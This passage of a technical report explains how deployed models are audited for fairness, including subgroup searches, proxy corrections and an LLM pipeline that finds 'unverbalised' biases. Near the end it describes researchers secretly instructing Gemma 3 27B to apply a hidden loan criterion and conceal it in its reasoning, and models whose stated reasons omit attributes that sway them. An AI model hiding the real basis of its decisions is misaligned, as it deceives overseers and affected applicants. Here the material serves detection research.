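Garg and colleagues also offer a practical method that uses the model's confidence in each prediction. If the model was wrong on 10% of old cases, the method finds the confidence level below which 10% of old cases fell. If 15% of new cases fall below that level, it estimates an error rate of 15%. On a range of image and text data sets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But the researchers say their proof applies to this method too. If the lender's model flagged the farm workers with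 high confidence, the method would count those flags as correct.

Without outcomes or assumptions, the women's false positive rate this year could be anything from 0% to 100%. The lender may publish 23% or 31% if it states the assumption behind the figure. It should not present the two as the ends of a range, because other kinds of shift would give figures outside that range.

### When the decision determines who has an outcome

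The lender in this example has so far lent to everyone, so it eventually learns who repays. Most lenders refuse some applicants and never find out whether those people would have repaid. Suppose the model flags 380 of 1,000 women and the lender refuses them all. Of the 620 it approves, 560 repay and 60 default. Anywhere from 0 to 380 of the refused women would have repaid, so the false positive rate for women lies between 0% and 380/940, or about 40%. If the figures for men are the same, the gap between the two rates could be as large as 40 percentage points in either direction, and waiting longer won't narrow that range.

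The lender can narrow the range for the false positive rate by approving some flagged applicants at random. Suppose it lends to a random 38 of the 380 flagged women, and 14 repay. It can then estimate that about 140 of the 380 would have repaid, which gives a false positive rate of 140/700, or 20%. This estimate is typically off by three or four percentage points because of chance, and the lender has to accept 24 defaults. Without random approvals, it can report only that about 10% of the women it approved defaulted and that the false positive rate is between 0% and 40%.

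Doctors have the same difficulty with diagnostic tests, because a patient who tests negative may never have the biopsy that would show whether the test was right. In other cases everyone has an outcome, but the prediction has changed it. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) discusses a model that predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. When the model flags a patient as high-risk, a clinician may book a follow-up appointment within five days, which may prevent the return. The flags therefore look wrong more often when clinicians respond to them more effectively.

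This can produce a gap between groups even if the model is equally accurate for both. Suppose it flags 100 patients who speak English and 100 who don't, and 60 in each group would return if nobody intervened. A follow-up appointment halves that risk. Clinicians book one for 90 of the English speakers and only 30 of the others, without regard to risk. Then 33 English speakers and 51 of the others return. A monitor that compared flags with recorded returns would wrongly show the model as less accurate for English speakers. It would not measure the actual problem, which is that the other patients got fewer appointments.

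Feng and colleagues argue that a monitor should instead estimate a causal quantity, which is how often the predictions would be right if every patient received a given treatment. To check predictions of what happens without a follow-up, the monitor uses only patients who didn't get one and weights each by one divided by their chance of not getting one. Among the flagged English speakers, 10 had no follow-up and 6 of those returned. Each had a 0.1 chance of going without, so the 6 count as 60. Among the other patients, 70 had no follow-up and 42 of those returned. Each had a 0.7 chance of going without, so the 42 also count as 60.

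The weights are valid under two conditions. Positivity requires that every kind of patient has some chance of each treatment. Conditional exchangeability requires that, among patients with the same records, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared. If clinicians book follow-ups for patients who look frail, and no field records frailty, exchangeability fails and nobody can tell from the data. Positivity is more likely to fail when the model is accurate, because clinicians then follow it more closely. A hospital can guarantee both conditions by assigning follow-ups partly at random, with known probabilities.

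Feng and colleagues compare three criteria for triggering an alarm. The most familiar requires the average share of correct predictions to stay above a set level, and a stricter one requires this in each listed subgroup. The strictest requires that, for every kind of patient, the predicted risk be no more extreme than the true risk, within a small tolerance. This criterion doesn't need positivity, but it is harder to interpret, and an alarm may mean only that the model was badly calibrated from the start.

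In simulations, the researchers raised patients' risk after the 500th patient and measured how quickly each method detected the change. A naive monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest when risk rose for everybody, partly because its measure had already dropped when the hospital started using the model, but it was one of the slowest in some other settings. Of the methods that adjusted for treatment, the one with the strictest criterion detected the change most reliably, especially when the change was small or affected few patients. Random assignment helped only when the change concerned the treatment that clinicians rarely chose. The strictest criterion covers every kind of patient in principle, but the program checked only three sets: all patients, one listed subgroup, and everyone outside that subgroup. It could detect harm to another subgroup only to the extent that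 the harm raised the errors in one of those sets.

### When nobody recorded the group

Many organisations don't know their applicants' ethnicity or religion, and some don't know the applicants' sex. *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics* distinguishes attributes that are missing, noisy, private or available only through a proxy, because each case needs different methods.

Where the law permits it, an organisation can ask people which group they belong to. Their answers are usually more accurate than guesses, but whether people answer may depend on the decision they received. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants in one group and 40% in another, then sends everyone a questionnaire. In the first group, 80% reply whether or not they were approved. In the second, 80% of approved applicants reply but only 40% of refused ones. Among those who reply, the approval rate is 60% in the first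 group and 57% in the second, so the 20-point gap appears to be only about 3 points. Asking before the decision prevents this distortion, though people who expect unfair treatment may still decline to answer.

A statistical proxy guesses membership from something on file, such as a surname or postcode. Suppose the two groups are equally large and the proxy is right about 80% of the people in each. The people it assigns to the first group are then 80% true members and 20% members of the second, and their approval rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40%, or 56%. For the people it assigns to the second group, the rate is 44%. The measured gap is therefore 12 points instead of 20. In general,

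measured gap = true gap × (a + b − 1),

where a and b are the shares of people in the two assigned groups who really belong there. The smaller gap also takes longer to detect. With the best fixed bet, the betting test needs about 209 pairs instead of 76.

A proxy understates the gap more when one group is small. If the second group is only 10% of applicants and the proxy still classifies 80% of each group correctly, most of the people it assigns to the second group belong to the first, and the measured gap drops to 5.6 points.

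An auditor who knows a and b can undo the error by dividing 12 by 0.6. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* deals with a related problem in search rankings, where a classifier has to infer the groups of the people or items in the results. Dividing by 0.6 works only if the proxy's mistakes are unrelated to the decisions. Suppose a model approves 60% of applicants from the north of a city and 40% from the south, whatever their group, and that 80% of one group live in the north and 80% of the other in the south. The true gap between the groups is 12 points. A proxy based on address would exaggerate it to 20, because it uses the same information as the model, and dividing by 0.6 would raise this to 33.

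In *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, Bharti and Clemens-Sewall use proxies to calculate an upper limit on how badly a model could violate multiaccuracy and multicalibration for the true groups. Multiaccuracy measures whether predictions are too high or too low on average within each of many groups, and multicalibration measures the same thing among group members with similar scores. They also show that adjusting a model to do well on the proxy groups can substantially reduce violations for the true groups. An upper limit avoids the false precision of a single corrected figure, but somebody still has to suspect an attribute before building a proxy for it.

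### Staying fair without knowing the group

Some recent methods are meant to keep a model fair after deployment without using a proxy. *AdapFair* (2024) leaves an existing classifier unchanged and covers cases where the protected attribute is missing in use. Taturyan and colleagues also tested their models without the attribute at prediction time. But both methods require the attribute in the training data, where they learn how group membership relates to the other inputs, and they rely on that relation later.

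The relation between an input and group membership can change without anyone noticing. Suppose a lender's model approves women 12 points less often than men because of career breaks. In the training data, 80% of women and 20% of men work part-time, so the lender raises the approval rate of part-time workers by 20 points. Women gain 16 points and men gain 4, which closes the gap. Some years later, half of each sex works part-time. Both now gain 10 points, so the 12-point gap returns. If there are equal numbers of men and women, half of all applicants work part-time in both periods, so a drift alarm on that input would not go off. Taturyan and colleagues changed only the proportions of the groups in their simulated deployment, so their experiments could not reveal such a failure.

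Other methods need less information about groups but more about outcomes. *E-FairDrift* forms candidate subgroups from signals such as the model's confidence and its errors, then tests each one as outcomes arrive. If outcomes are scarce, it checks a sample of cases chosen with known probabilities. It detected harm to hidden subgroups in 53% of data streams with a medium shift and 77% of those with a large one, close to the results of a monitor given the hidden groups. It raised no alarms in 30 streams without a shift, but a method that raises false alarms in 5% of streams would have about a one-in-five chance of the same result.

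By contrast, *DriftFair* (Hulcelle, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the protected attribute throughout. The system looks for regions of the data where the model is often wrong, checks whether the attribute helps to define them, and retrains the model if the regions grow or fairness worsens. The paper's study of home ownership excluded every census record with a missing value, which removed 40% of the data in an average state. If people with incomplete records differ from the rest, the results may not apply to them. The paper also cites a comparison in which no existing method stayed fully robust when the inputs of particular subgroups shifted a lot.

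A lender that relies on a proxy can report the gap between the groups the proxy assigns, along with the proxy's error rate and when that rate was last measured. A lender that uses neither a proxy nor recorded groups can say only that its model was fair in the training data and is still fair if certain relations have held. It could check by asking a new random sample of applicants their sex. With 250 women and 250 men, chance typically moves the measured gap by four or five points, so the returning gap of 12 points would usually be visible.

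## Searching recorded data for groups nobody listed

The monitors described so far compare groups that somebody has named. A program can instead generate groups from the recorded fields and look for the ones a model treats worst. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the standard example of what this can catch. A population consists of equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a model approves only two of the four combinations:

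| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White applicants | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All applicants | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A monitor for sex would find no gap here, and neither would a monitor for race.

### A definition that weights groups by size

Nobody can demand equal treatment for every conceivable group. Any model that makes mistakes is unfair to the set of people it got wrong, if someone draws a group around them afterwards. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a chosen kind of rule can describe, such as "female and over 60". For each group they calculate

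(group's share of the population) × |group's selection rate − overall selection rate|.

A model satisfies subgroup fairness if, for every group, the group's share of the population multiplied by the gap between its approval rate and the average stays within a tolerance γ. In the example, Black men are a quarter of the population and their approval rate is 50 points above average, so the product is 0.125. The version for false positive rates compares those rates instead, and the group's share counts only members who don't have the outcome being predicted.

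The weighting stops chance results in tiny groups from dominating the audit, but it can also let a model pass despite serious harm to a small group. Suppose 15 of the lender's 2,000 borrowers are farm workers who repaid, and the model wrongly flagged 12 of them (80%), compared with 10% of all borrowers who repaid. The group's share of borrowers (0.0075) times the difference in rates (0.7) is about 0.005, so the model passes if the tolerance is 0.01.

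### Finding the worst group by prediction

Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing for subgroup fairness is equivalent to a familiar learning task, predicting the model's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If the model treats all groups alike, the attributes don't help predict its decisions. Any rule that predicts them better than chance therefore describes a group that the model treats differently.

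The algebra is simplest when the model approves half of all applicants. Take a group with a share α of the population and an approval rate of ½ + β. An auditor who guesses "approved" for everyone in the group and "refused" for everyone else is right with probability

½ + 2αβ.

The group with the largest weighted gap therefore also predicts best. In the example, "Black men" gives 75% accuracy, because the guess is wrong only for white women. For other approval rates, the auditor can score each person as their decision (1 or 0) minus the overall approval rate, then look for the group with the largest total score. Dividing that total by the population size gives the weighted gap.

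Learning theorists have shown that, under standard assumptions, no efficient program can always find the best rule, even among simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes. Finding the worst-treated group is an equivalent problem, so no efficient program can always do that either. The obstacle is computing time, since d yes-or-no attributes define at least 2^d groups, while the number of records needed grows only in proportion to d. In practice, methods such as logistic regression routinely get good results on learning problems that are hard in theory, and an auditor can use the same methods. If such a method finds a group, anyone can check by counting that the group is treated badly, but the method may also miss a badly treated group and find nothing.

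Kearns and colleagues used linear regression as the auditor in their experiments. In the example with four combinations, a linear regression on sex and race would find nothing, because neither attribute on its own is related to the decisions. To detect the bias, somebody would have to add a column for the combination or choose another method.

### A game between a learner and an auditor

The same search can help train a fairer model. In each round of a game, the auditor finds the group with the largest violation under the average of all the models so far. The learner then trains a new model, with a penalty for treating the groups found so far differently. The final system picks one of these models at random for each decision.

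Kearns and colleagues tried this on records of 1,994 American communities. The learner used 122 features to predict which communities were among the 30% with the most violent crime, and the auditor searched 18 attributes, mostly about race. The game produced a range of compromises, from about 12% error with an unfairness of 0.025 to about 21% error with no unfairness. For comparison, predicting low crime everywhere would give 30% error. An unfairness of 0.025 could mean a 25-point gap in false positive rates for a group whose low-crime communities make up a tenth of the data. The researchers trained and audited on the same records, so "no unfairness" means only that the regression found none in those records.

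### The arithmetic of searching

Suppose a lender records ten attributes with four possible values each. A group definition either requires one of the four values or ignores the attribute, which gives 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, definitions. If the model were perfectly fair and the lender could test every group at the 5% level, about 488,000 tests would be false positives. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. A group is then flagged only if its p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the model were fair, is below about 5 in a billion.

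This requirement can often be met. A p-value of 5% corresponds to a gap of 1.96 standard errors, and one of 5 in a billion to 5.84. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of people, so a gap of a given size needs about nine times as many people to pass the stricter test. Twenty attributes would give 95 trillion definitions but raise the requirement only to 8.1 standard errors. Severe harm can pass the stricter test even in a tiny group. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of all repayers, it would flag 12 or more of 15 farm workers who repaid by chance about three times in ten billion.

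Moderate harm to small groups is harder to confirm. Suppose the lender has 100,000 applicants, each attribute's values are equally common, and the attributes are unrelated. A definition that fixes four attributes covers about 391 people, one that fixes five covers 98, and one that fixes all ten usually covers nobody. With a minimum group size of 100, only about 62,000 definitions remain, and the required gap falls to 4.9 standard errors. If the model flags 20% of applicants, the lender can confirm a gap in a group of 391 only if it is at least ten percentage points, compared with four if somebody had named that group beforehand.

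Another remedy is to search one half of the data, pick the 20 worst groups, and test only those on the other half. The lender then corrects for 20 tests instead of 62,000. About 195 members of the group are in the second half, and a gap of nine points is enough to confirm the harm if the group made the top 20 in the first half. The second half also gives a more accurate estimate of the gap, since a group may look worst in the first half partly by chance. The lender can then add any confirmed group to the list that a sequential test monitors.

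*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses "resolution limit" for the point at which the uncertainty about a group's gap exceeds the gap. It proposes to score each group by its significant excess, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. If two groups have a gap of 12 points, one with an interval from 3 to 21 scores 3, and one with an interval from −3 to 27 scores zero. A score of zero can mean either that the model treats the group fairly or that the group is too small to tell, so an auditor should publish the intervals as well.

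### Slices and trees

Machine learning engineers call a subset of the data a slice, and they search for slices on which a model makes unusually many errors. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) describes a tool for this called SliceFinder. SliceFinder can train a decision tree to separate the model's errors from its correct predictions, which divides the data into slices that don't overlap. Or it can start with slices defined by one value and combine them, which takes longer and produces overlapping slices. Users can then sort the slices by size and by how much worse the model does on them.

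*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) describes how SliceLine searches level by level. SliceLine first examines every slice defined by a single value, drops those below a minimum size, and scores the rest on a combination of size and error. It then does the same for pairs of values, and so on up to a chosen depth. Dropping a small slice can't make the search miss a slice that meets the minimum size, because every part of the dropped slice is also too small.

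*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) adapts a method that test designers use to find exam questions that are harder for one group than for another of equal ability. To check age, for example, the program sorts people by age and keeps a running total of the model's errors, each measured relative to the average error. The total stays near zero if errors are unrelated to age, but if the model overrates everyone under 25, the total climbs until 25 and then falls back. If the largest deviation from zero is statistically significant, the program splits the data at that point and repeats the process within each part.

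A second running total, of squared errors, separates variance from bias. Bias here means only that predictions are too high or too low on average. An essay-marking program that marks non-native speakers half a grade too low on average is biased against them. One that marks some of them accurately and others arbitrarily has high variance for them, which often means the developers need more data about that group.

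Debelak tested the method on simulated essay marks. Each essay had five yes-or-no attributes, and in the biased data sets one of them shifted the average error by 0.2 marks. FairTree used either the running total or a slower permutation test. The table gives the share of data sets in which each method raised an alarm:

| Essays and planted bias | FairTree, running total | FairTree, permutation | SliceLine, tuned |
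|---|---|---|---|
| 200, none | 2.7% | 5.4% | 76.0% |
| 200, 0.2 marks | 42.8% | 6.2% | 78.0% |
| 500, none | 3.1% | 4.0% | 25.6% |
| 500, 0.2 marks | 93.5% | 9.0% | 33.9% |
| 1,000, none | 4.6% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 1,000, 0.2 marks | 100% | 17.4% | 13.8% |

With its default setting, SliceLine raised no alarms. The comparison somewhat favours FairTree, because SliceLine received only the size of each error, not its direction, and because it is designed to rank slices rather than test them. Still, an auditor with 200 records would learn almost nothing from an alarm by the tuned version.

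Bias was much harder to detect when it affected a smaller group. With 500 essays and a bias of 0.25 marks, the running total detected the bias in 91% of data sets when it affected 100 essays, but in only 32% when it affected 50. Correlated attributes made the cause of bias harder to identify. In one simulation, boys and girls tended to choose different topics, and the marking program penalised one topic whoever wrote about it. FairTree raised an alarm in every run, but identified the topic as the cause in only 66% of them.

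Debelak also planted an error in a model's predictions on American census data by raising them for everyone under 25, and FairTree found it. When Debelak first grouped ages into decades, as many slice finders require, FairTree put the break at 35 instead of 25. The lender could miss the farm workers in the same way if its file recorded only "twelve or fewer paydays a year", because that band would also include everyone on a monthly salary.

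A tree that tests one attribute at a time has the same weakness as linear regression. In the example with four combinations, it would find no difference by sex or by race and stop before testing any combination. In every run, FairTree detected a planted bias against boys who wrote on one topic, but that bias also lowered the average mark for boys overall, which allowed the tree to make its first split. A search through all pairs of values, like SliceLine's, would find the four combinations if it counted approvals instead of errors.

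### Scans within a protected class

*Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2023) describes a program called Conditional Bias Scan. The auditor names a protected class, such as Black defendants, and the program searches within it for the subgroup that fares worst compared with similar people outside the class. It compares Black women, for instance, with other women. The program first estimates what the model would have predicted for each member of the class, or what outcome to expect, if class membership made no difference. It then looks for the subgroup whose actual predictions or outcomes deviate most from these estimates.

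A subgroup can include any set of values for each field, such as "charged with a felony, and zero to five earlier offences". Ten fields of four values each allow 15¹⁰, or about 577 billion, subgroups. The program starts from a random subgroup and changes one field at a time to raise the score. Because of a mathematical property of the score, it has to check only four of the 15 possible sets of values for each field. It stops when no change raises the score, then repeats the search from other starting points. Because a search of so many subgroups can find a high score by chance, the program compares its best score with the best scores from searches of data in which class membership makes no difference.

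The researchers planted biases in 100 data sets built from COMPAS records and measured how closely the reported subgroup overlapped with the biased one. The scan did better than the auditor that Kearns and colleagues had used, except when the bias affected the whole protected class, where the older auditor sometimes did about as well. When the researchers raised both the true and the predicted risk of a subgroup, so that the predictions remained accurate, the versions of the scan that compare error rates still reported it, as expected from the conflict between measures described earlier, but the versions that compare outcomes among people with similar predictions did not.

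On the real COMPAS scores, the scan for false positive rates flagged Black men. Among men who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 44% of Black defendants and 19% of others as high-risk. For men and women together, the figures were 42% and 20%, so most of this finding is the already known racial gap. A less familiar result was that men aged 25 or over with at most five earlier offences reoffended less often than younger men with similar records and scores, although the scores were about equally accurate for older and younger defendants overall.

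Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, warn that an apparent bias against a combination of attributes may only be the sum of the biases against each one. Suppose a language model rates women five points lower than men and members of one caste five points lower than everyone else. Women of that caste will score ten points lower than men of other castes even if the combination has no effect of its own, yet many audits would report an intersectional bias. Rahul and colleagues first calculate the gap that the separate attributes predict and then test what is left over. Much of the reported bias could have come from single attributes, but a small number of genuine interactions remained. A ten-point loss harms a woman equally in either case, but the distinction matters for repairs because correcting each attribute separately would be enough only if the combination has no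 additional effect.

Other searches look for the circumstances in which known groups fare worst. For face analysis, *CIFA* (2026) crosses demographic attributes with contextual ones and ranks the resulting groups. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) presents a method for outside auditors who can only query a model. Each query includes people from different protected groups, and the auditor uses the answers to learn a probe, a simple function that describes how the model treats the groups relative to one another. The auditor can then estimate the largest parity gap and describe the regions where the gap is large or small. One version works even if the model's owner falsifies some of the answers, as long as the chance of corruption stays below one half. The auditor must still supply the protected groups, so a probe can show where women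 fare worse than men but can't identify a new group to examine, such as farm workers.

### Clustering in the Netherlands

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch Executive Agency for Education (DUO) used a risk score to decide which students to investigate. Students who lived away from their parents could get a larger grant, and some gave false addresses to get it. The score depended mainly on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address, and 60 or more counted as high-risk. A vocational student aged 15 to 18 in the same postcode as their parents could score 144, while a university student over 25 who lived more than 50 kilometres away scored 4. In 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background and announced €61 million in compensation.

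In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a clustering tool could have pointed to the problem without data on migration background. The tool starts with all students in one cluster. It repeatedly takes the cluster in which the risk label varies most and splits it into two sets of similar students. It keeps the split if both parts are large enough and the share of high-risk labels in at least one is no lower than in the original cluster. The researchers built the clusters from 80% of the students and tested the differences between them on the remaining 20%, with a Bonferroni correction. Testing on the same students would have been misleading because the tool looks for clusters that differ.

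For the 2014 data, covering 214,599 students, the tool returned three clusters:

| Students in the cluster | High-risk | Estimated non-European background | Typical members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56,354 | 3% | 10% | University students living far from their parents |
| 123,203 | 19% | 17% | Students in higher professional education |
| 35,042 | 50% | 41% | Vocational students living near their parents |

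The differences held up in the test data. On data from 2019, the tool found two clusters with a similar contrast.

This is limited evidence of discovery, because the tool formed clusters from the same three characteristics that determined the score. It largely recovered a rule that anyone with DUO's scoring table could have read. Recovering the rule would have been more useful with an opaque model. The link to migration background came from national statistics, which DUO had requested because people had already raised concerns. Without those figures, an official would have seen that vocational students living near their parents got high scores, but not the link to migration background. The researchers set the minimum cluster size at 5,000 students or more for the 2014 data and 1,000 or more for the smaller 2019 data, so the tool could not have isolated a group of a few hundred. They measured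 only how often students received a high-risk label, because DUO had checked the true living situation of just 3,179 students. Holstege and colleagues present the tool as a starting point for human experts and say that it can't establish unlawful discrimination by itself.

### What people make of the results

A slice from a table comes with a description, such as "renters under thirty". A slice of photographs usually doesn't, so somebody has to look at the pictures and guess what they have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well people do this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. They asked 15 computer science students to study slices from a model that detects objects in photographs and describe the group on which it failed. The researchers looked for other photographs that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy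 on those photographs was more than 20 points below its accuracy for that type of object.

When the students saw a random selection of the model's errors, 35% of their descriptions were correct. The figure was 49% with slices from a tool called PlaneSpot and 73% with slices from one called Domino. Only Domino's advantage over the random selection was statistically significant. For three-quarters of the tools' slices, the three students who saw the same slice did not all describe the same group.

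A student's description was no more likely to be correct if it matched at least 15 of the 20 pictures in a slice. Of these descriptions, 60% were right, about the same as for the tools' slices overall. This is probably because the tools select pictures the model gets wrong. Suppose a model detects giraffes in 180 of 200 photographs taken through a fence. A tool might put the other 20 in one slice, and anyone who saw it would conclude that the model fails on giraffes behind fences, although it detects 90% of them.

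The remedy is to collect new examples that fit the description and measure the model's accuracy on them. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) treats slice discovery as a way to generate hypotheses and offers a separate tool that looks for all the examples matching a description. Newer tools attach words to slices from the start. *CB-SLICE* (2026) forms slices from named concepts and works better when it uses only the concepts most closely tied to errors. *HiBug2* (2025) notes that nobody has a definitive list of a model's true error slices to score such tools against. It also found that fixing one slice can improve others that overlap with it, so a tool that reports 40 slices has not necessarily found 40 separate faults.

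### Recorded fields and the chosen measure

These searches can find groups that nobody listed if the fields describe them. In Amsterdam, a search of every recorded field would have tested parenthood even if nobody suspected a problem. People still have to choose the columns. Kearns and colleagues define groups only by protected attributes, and their auditor doesn't need the other fields. It would miss the farm workers unless somebody thought to calculate the number of paydays from the payment dates and add it as a column. Adding columns has only a small statistical drawback, as the step from ten attributes to twenty showed, though it can make the search much slower.

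Searching more groups doesn't correct a poor measure. In the American hospital, a search that compared predicted with actual cost would have found no grounds to report Black patients as a group, however many combinations it tried. A search also can't form a group from something that no column records, such as the dialect in which an applicant explains why they want the loan.

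## Using language models to propose biases nobody listed

A language model can read the explanation a loan applicant writes and suggest attributes that the lender's data has no column for, such as the applicant's tone or command of English. It can also rewrite the application so that only one of these attributes changes. If the lender's model approves one version clearly more often than the other, the attribute is affecting its decisions.

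Researchers used such paired variations long before language models existed. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, describe an experiment in Boston and Chicago in which fictitious résumés with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. People chose the attribute and wrote the résumés, two steps that Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated in *Biases in the Blind Spot*.

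Their pipeline audits language models that write out their reasoning and then give a yes-or-no decision. It looks for attributes that change a model's decisions but that the model doesn't cite as reasons. The researchers call these unverbalised biases, using "bias" in the statistical sense.

### From thirty applications to paired versions

The pipeline first sorts the applications into ten clusters of similar texts. It takes three from each cluster and gives these 30 to a proposing model, OpenAI's o3. It prompts o3 to list attributes that might influence a malicious or biased person's decision, especially those that should have no influence, such as protected attributes. o3 receives none of the audited model's decisions. For each attribute it suggests, it writes one instruction for adding the attribute to an application and another for removing it.

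A cheaper model follows these instructions to write two versions of each application. It might change "Neil" to "Neila" to vary gender, or add "Fluent in Spanish" to a résumé to vary Spanish ability. Another model then checks up to 100 pairs per attribute for other changes that could affect the decision. The pipeline keeps an attribute only if at least three-quarters of its pairs pass.

This check removed 235 of 556 candidate attributes, or 42%. Résumés were the hardest case, because it is hard to change one thing about a career without changing the candidate's qualifications. A test of school prestige, for example, compared a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a two-year degree from a community college. A test of age gave older candidates extra jobs going back twenty years, and so more experience. None of the sampled pairs isolated age, so the pipeline dropped that test, although age is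 an obvious bias to check for in hiring.

### Comparing the decisions

The audited model judges each version separately, without seeing the other. Suppose the lender tests its model for formal tone on 1,000 applications:

| | Casual version approved | Casual version refused |
|---|---|---|
| Formal version approved | 600 | 65 |
| Formal version refused | 35 | 300 |

The model approves 66.5% of the formal versions and 63.5% of the casual ones, a gap of three points. Only the 100 discordant pairs, in which the two decisions differ, help to show whether the gap is real. If tone made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

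χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c),

where b and c are the two discordant counts. Here it gives (30 − 1)²/100, or 8.41, and chance alone would produce a value at least that high about 0.4% of the time.

That would be convincing if tone were the only attribute tested. If the pipeline tests 100 attributes, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold from 5% to 0.05%, and the result no longer passes. A split of 68 to 32 would pass, and so would the original proportions in twice as many applications (130 to 70). Gao and colleagues applied the same test to GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, with 24,024 pairs of résumés. The model accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of only 2.1 percentage points that still gives a χ² of 186.

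To save money, Arcuschin and colleagues test in stages, starting with 20 applications from each cluster and doubling that number each time. The pipeline stops testing an attribute early if the evidence is overwhelming. With a final threshold of 0.05%, stopping halfway through the data would require a result that chance produces about once in a million tests. The pipeline also drops an attribute when its chance of reaching significance falls below 1%. These rules cut the cost by about a third, and the whole study cost about $5,000.

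Finally, the pipeline discards biases that are explicit in the audited model's reasoning. A checking model searches that reasoning for places where the attribute serves as a justification. The pipeline drops the attribute if this happens in more than 30% of responses to the original applications, or in more than 30% of the discordant pairs. In the hiring test of Claude Sonnet 4, the pipeline started with 90 attributes. It dropped 65 because the model cited them, and another 19 did not reach significance, which left six.

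### What it found

The researchers audited seven models from 2025 on three tasks: choosing candidates to interview for a software job, approving loans, and admitting students to a university. The résumés were real, and the loan and university applications were synthetic. Each attribute that reached the final stage had between 766 and 2,500 pairs.

The pipeline reported 52 effects. Of these, 46 concerned gender, race, ethnicity or religion, and all of them favoured women or minority groups. They include the gender and race effects that other researchers had already found by hand in the same résumés. The other six concerned three attributes that nobody had listed:

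| Attribute | Task | Extra approvals, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish ability | Hiring | QwQ-32B 4.0 |
| Good English | Loans | Gemma 3 12B 3.5, Gemma 3 27B 4.8, Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.1 |
| Formal tone | Loans | Gemma 3 12B 3.3, Gemma 3 27B 4.4 |

The total of 52 includes some biases more than once, because the proposer often generated several tests for the same bias. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's six hiring effects consist of four versions of a gender effect and two of a race effect.

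In one pair of loan applications, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. Claude Sonnet 4 refused the loan when the application described him as Caucasian, citing a suspicious income for a janitor and possible fraud, but called the same income strong and approved the loan when he was described as African American. A single pair is weak evidence because these models' answers involve some randomness and may differ even for identical text. Over 1,490 pairs, however, Claude approved the minority versions six percentage points more often.

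That was the largest effect. The smallest was 1.5 points and the average was 3.4. Arcuschin and colleagues say readers should treat these sizes as lower bounds, because strict thresholds suppress borderline findings. But strict thresholds also tend to exaggerate the sizes of the findings that remain, because an attribute passes more easily when chance has inflated its effect. The published confidence intervals for a third of the effects include zero, although all 52 effects passed a much stricter test. The intervals are wider than they need to be, because the method used to calculate them treats the paired versions as unrelated samples.

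To test the pipeline, the researchers secretly instructed Gemma 3 27B to decide loans by a particular attribute and to hide this in its reasoning. The pipeline detected 34 of 40 planted biases (85%) and always got the direction right. It missed the other six because the checking model mistook ordinary financial reasoning for a mention of the attribute. The researchers also repeated the loan audit of Gemma 3 12B five times, and no two runs contradicted each other. The pipeline found a gender effect every time, effects of good English and formal tone four times, and an effect of minority ethnicity twice.

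The new attributes did not carry over consistently to other tasks. Formal tone had no significant effect on hiring decisions. Spanish ability had no significant effect on loan decisions, though the researchers tested it there on Gemma 3 12B rather than on the model where they had found it. Good English raised hiring by 21.5 points, but the model's stated reasons included it. Biases found in one task are therefore a poor guide to those in another, which is a reason to run a new search for each task.

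### Biases that the model admits

An organization that wants to know what affects its model's decisions should also keep the discarded attributes, some of which had much larger effects than anything in the final results. Living near the job raised acceptance by 20 points, and a stated willingness to learn raised it by 18. Both are plausible reasons to hire someone, but a model can also openly state an unacceptable reason.

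A report of no biases can be misleading. The pipeline found no unverbalised biases in Grok 4.1 Fast's university admissions decisions, but the pipeline had dropped 87% of the attributes before testing because Grok's responses mentioned them so often. One race-related attribute came up in 67.5% of Grok's ordinary responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. Grok guessed applicants' ethnicity from their names and sometimes counted it in their favour. The pipeline didn't measure how much the dropped attributes changed Grok's decisions.

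The 30% limit can also lead the pipeline to report a bias as unverbalised when the model cites the attribute every time it affects a decision. Suppose a model's decisions differ in 200 of 1,000 pairs, 120 in one direction and 80 in the other. Of these differences, 160 could come from the model's randomness and only 40 from the attribute. If the model cited the attribute in exactly those 40 pairs, the rate would be 20% of the discordant pairs, which is below the limit, and the pipeline would still report the bias as unverbalised. The rates published for individual examples, between 1% and about 12%, are mostly too low to be explained this way.

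### Two other ways to search

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) looks for biases in language models that judge which of two answers to a question is better. It starts with a library of seven known biases, such as a preference for longer answers. A teacher model rewrites wrong answers to appeal to one of these biases. Whenever the judge picks a wrong answer, it has to explain its choice and then elaborate on the explanation. The teacher reads these explanations, names any new biases it finds and merges duplicates. Unlike o3 in the earlier pipeline, the teacher bases its proposals on the judge's behaviour.

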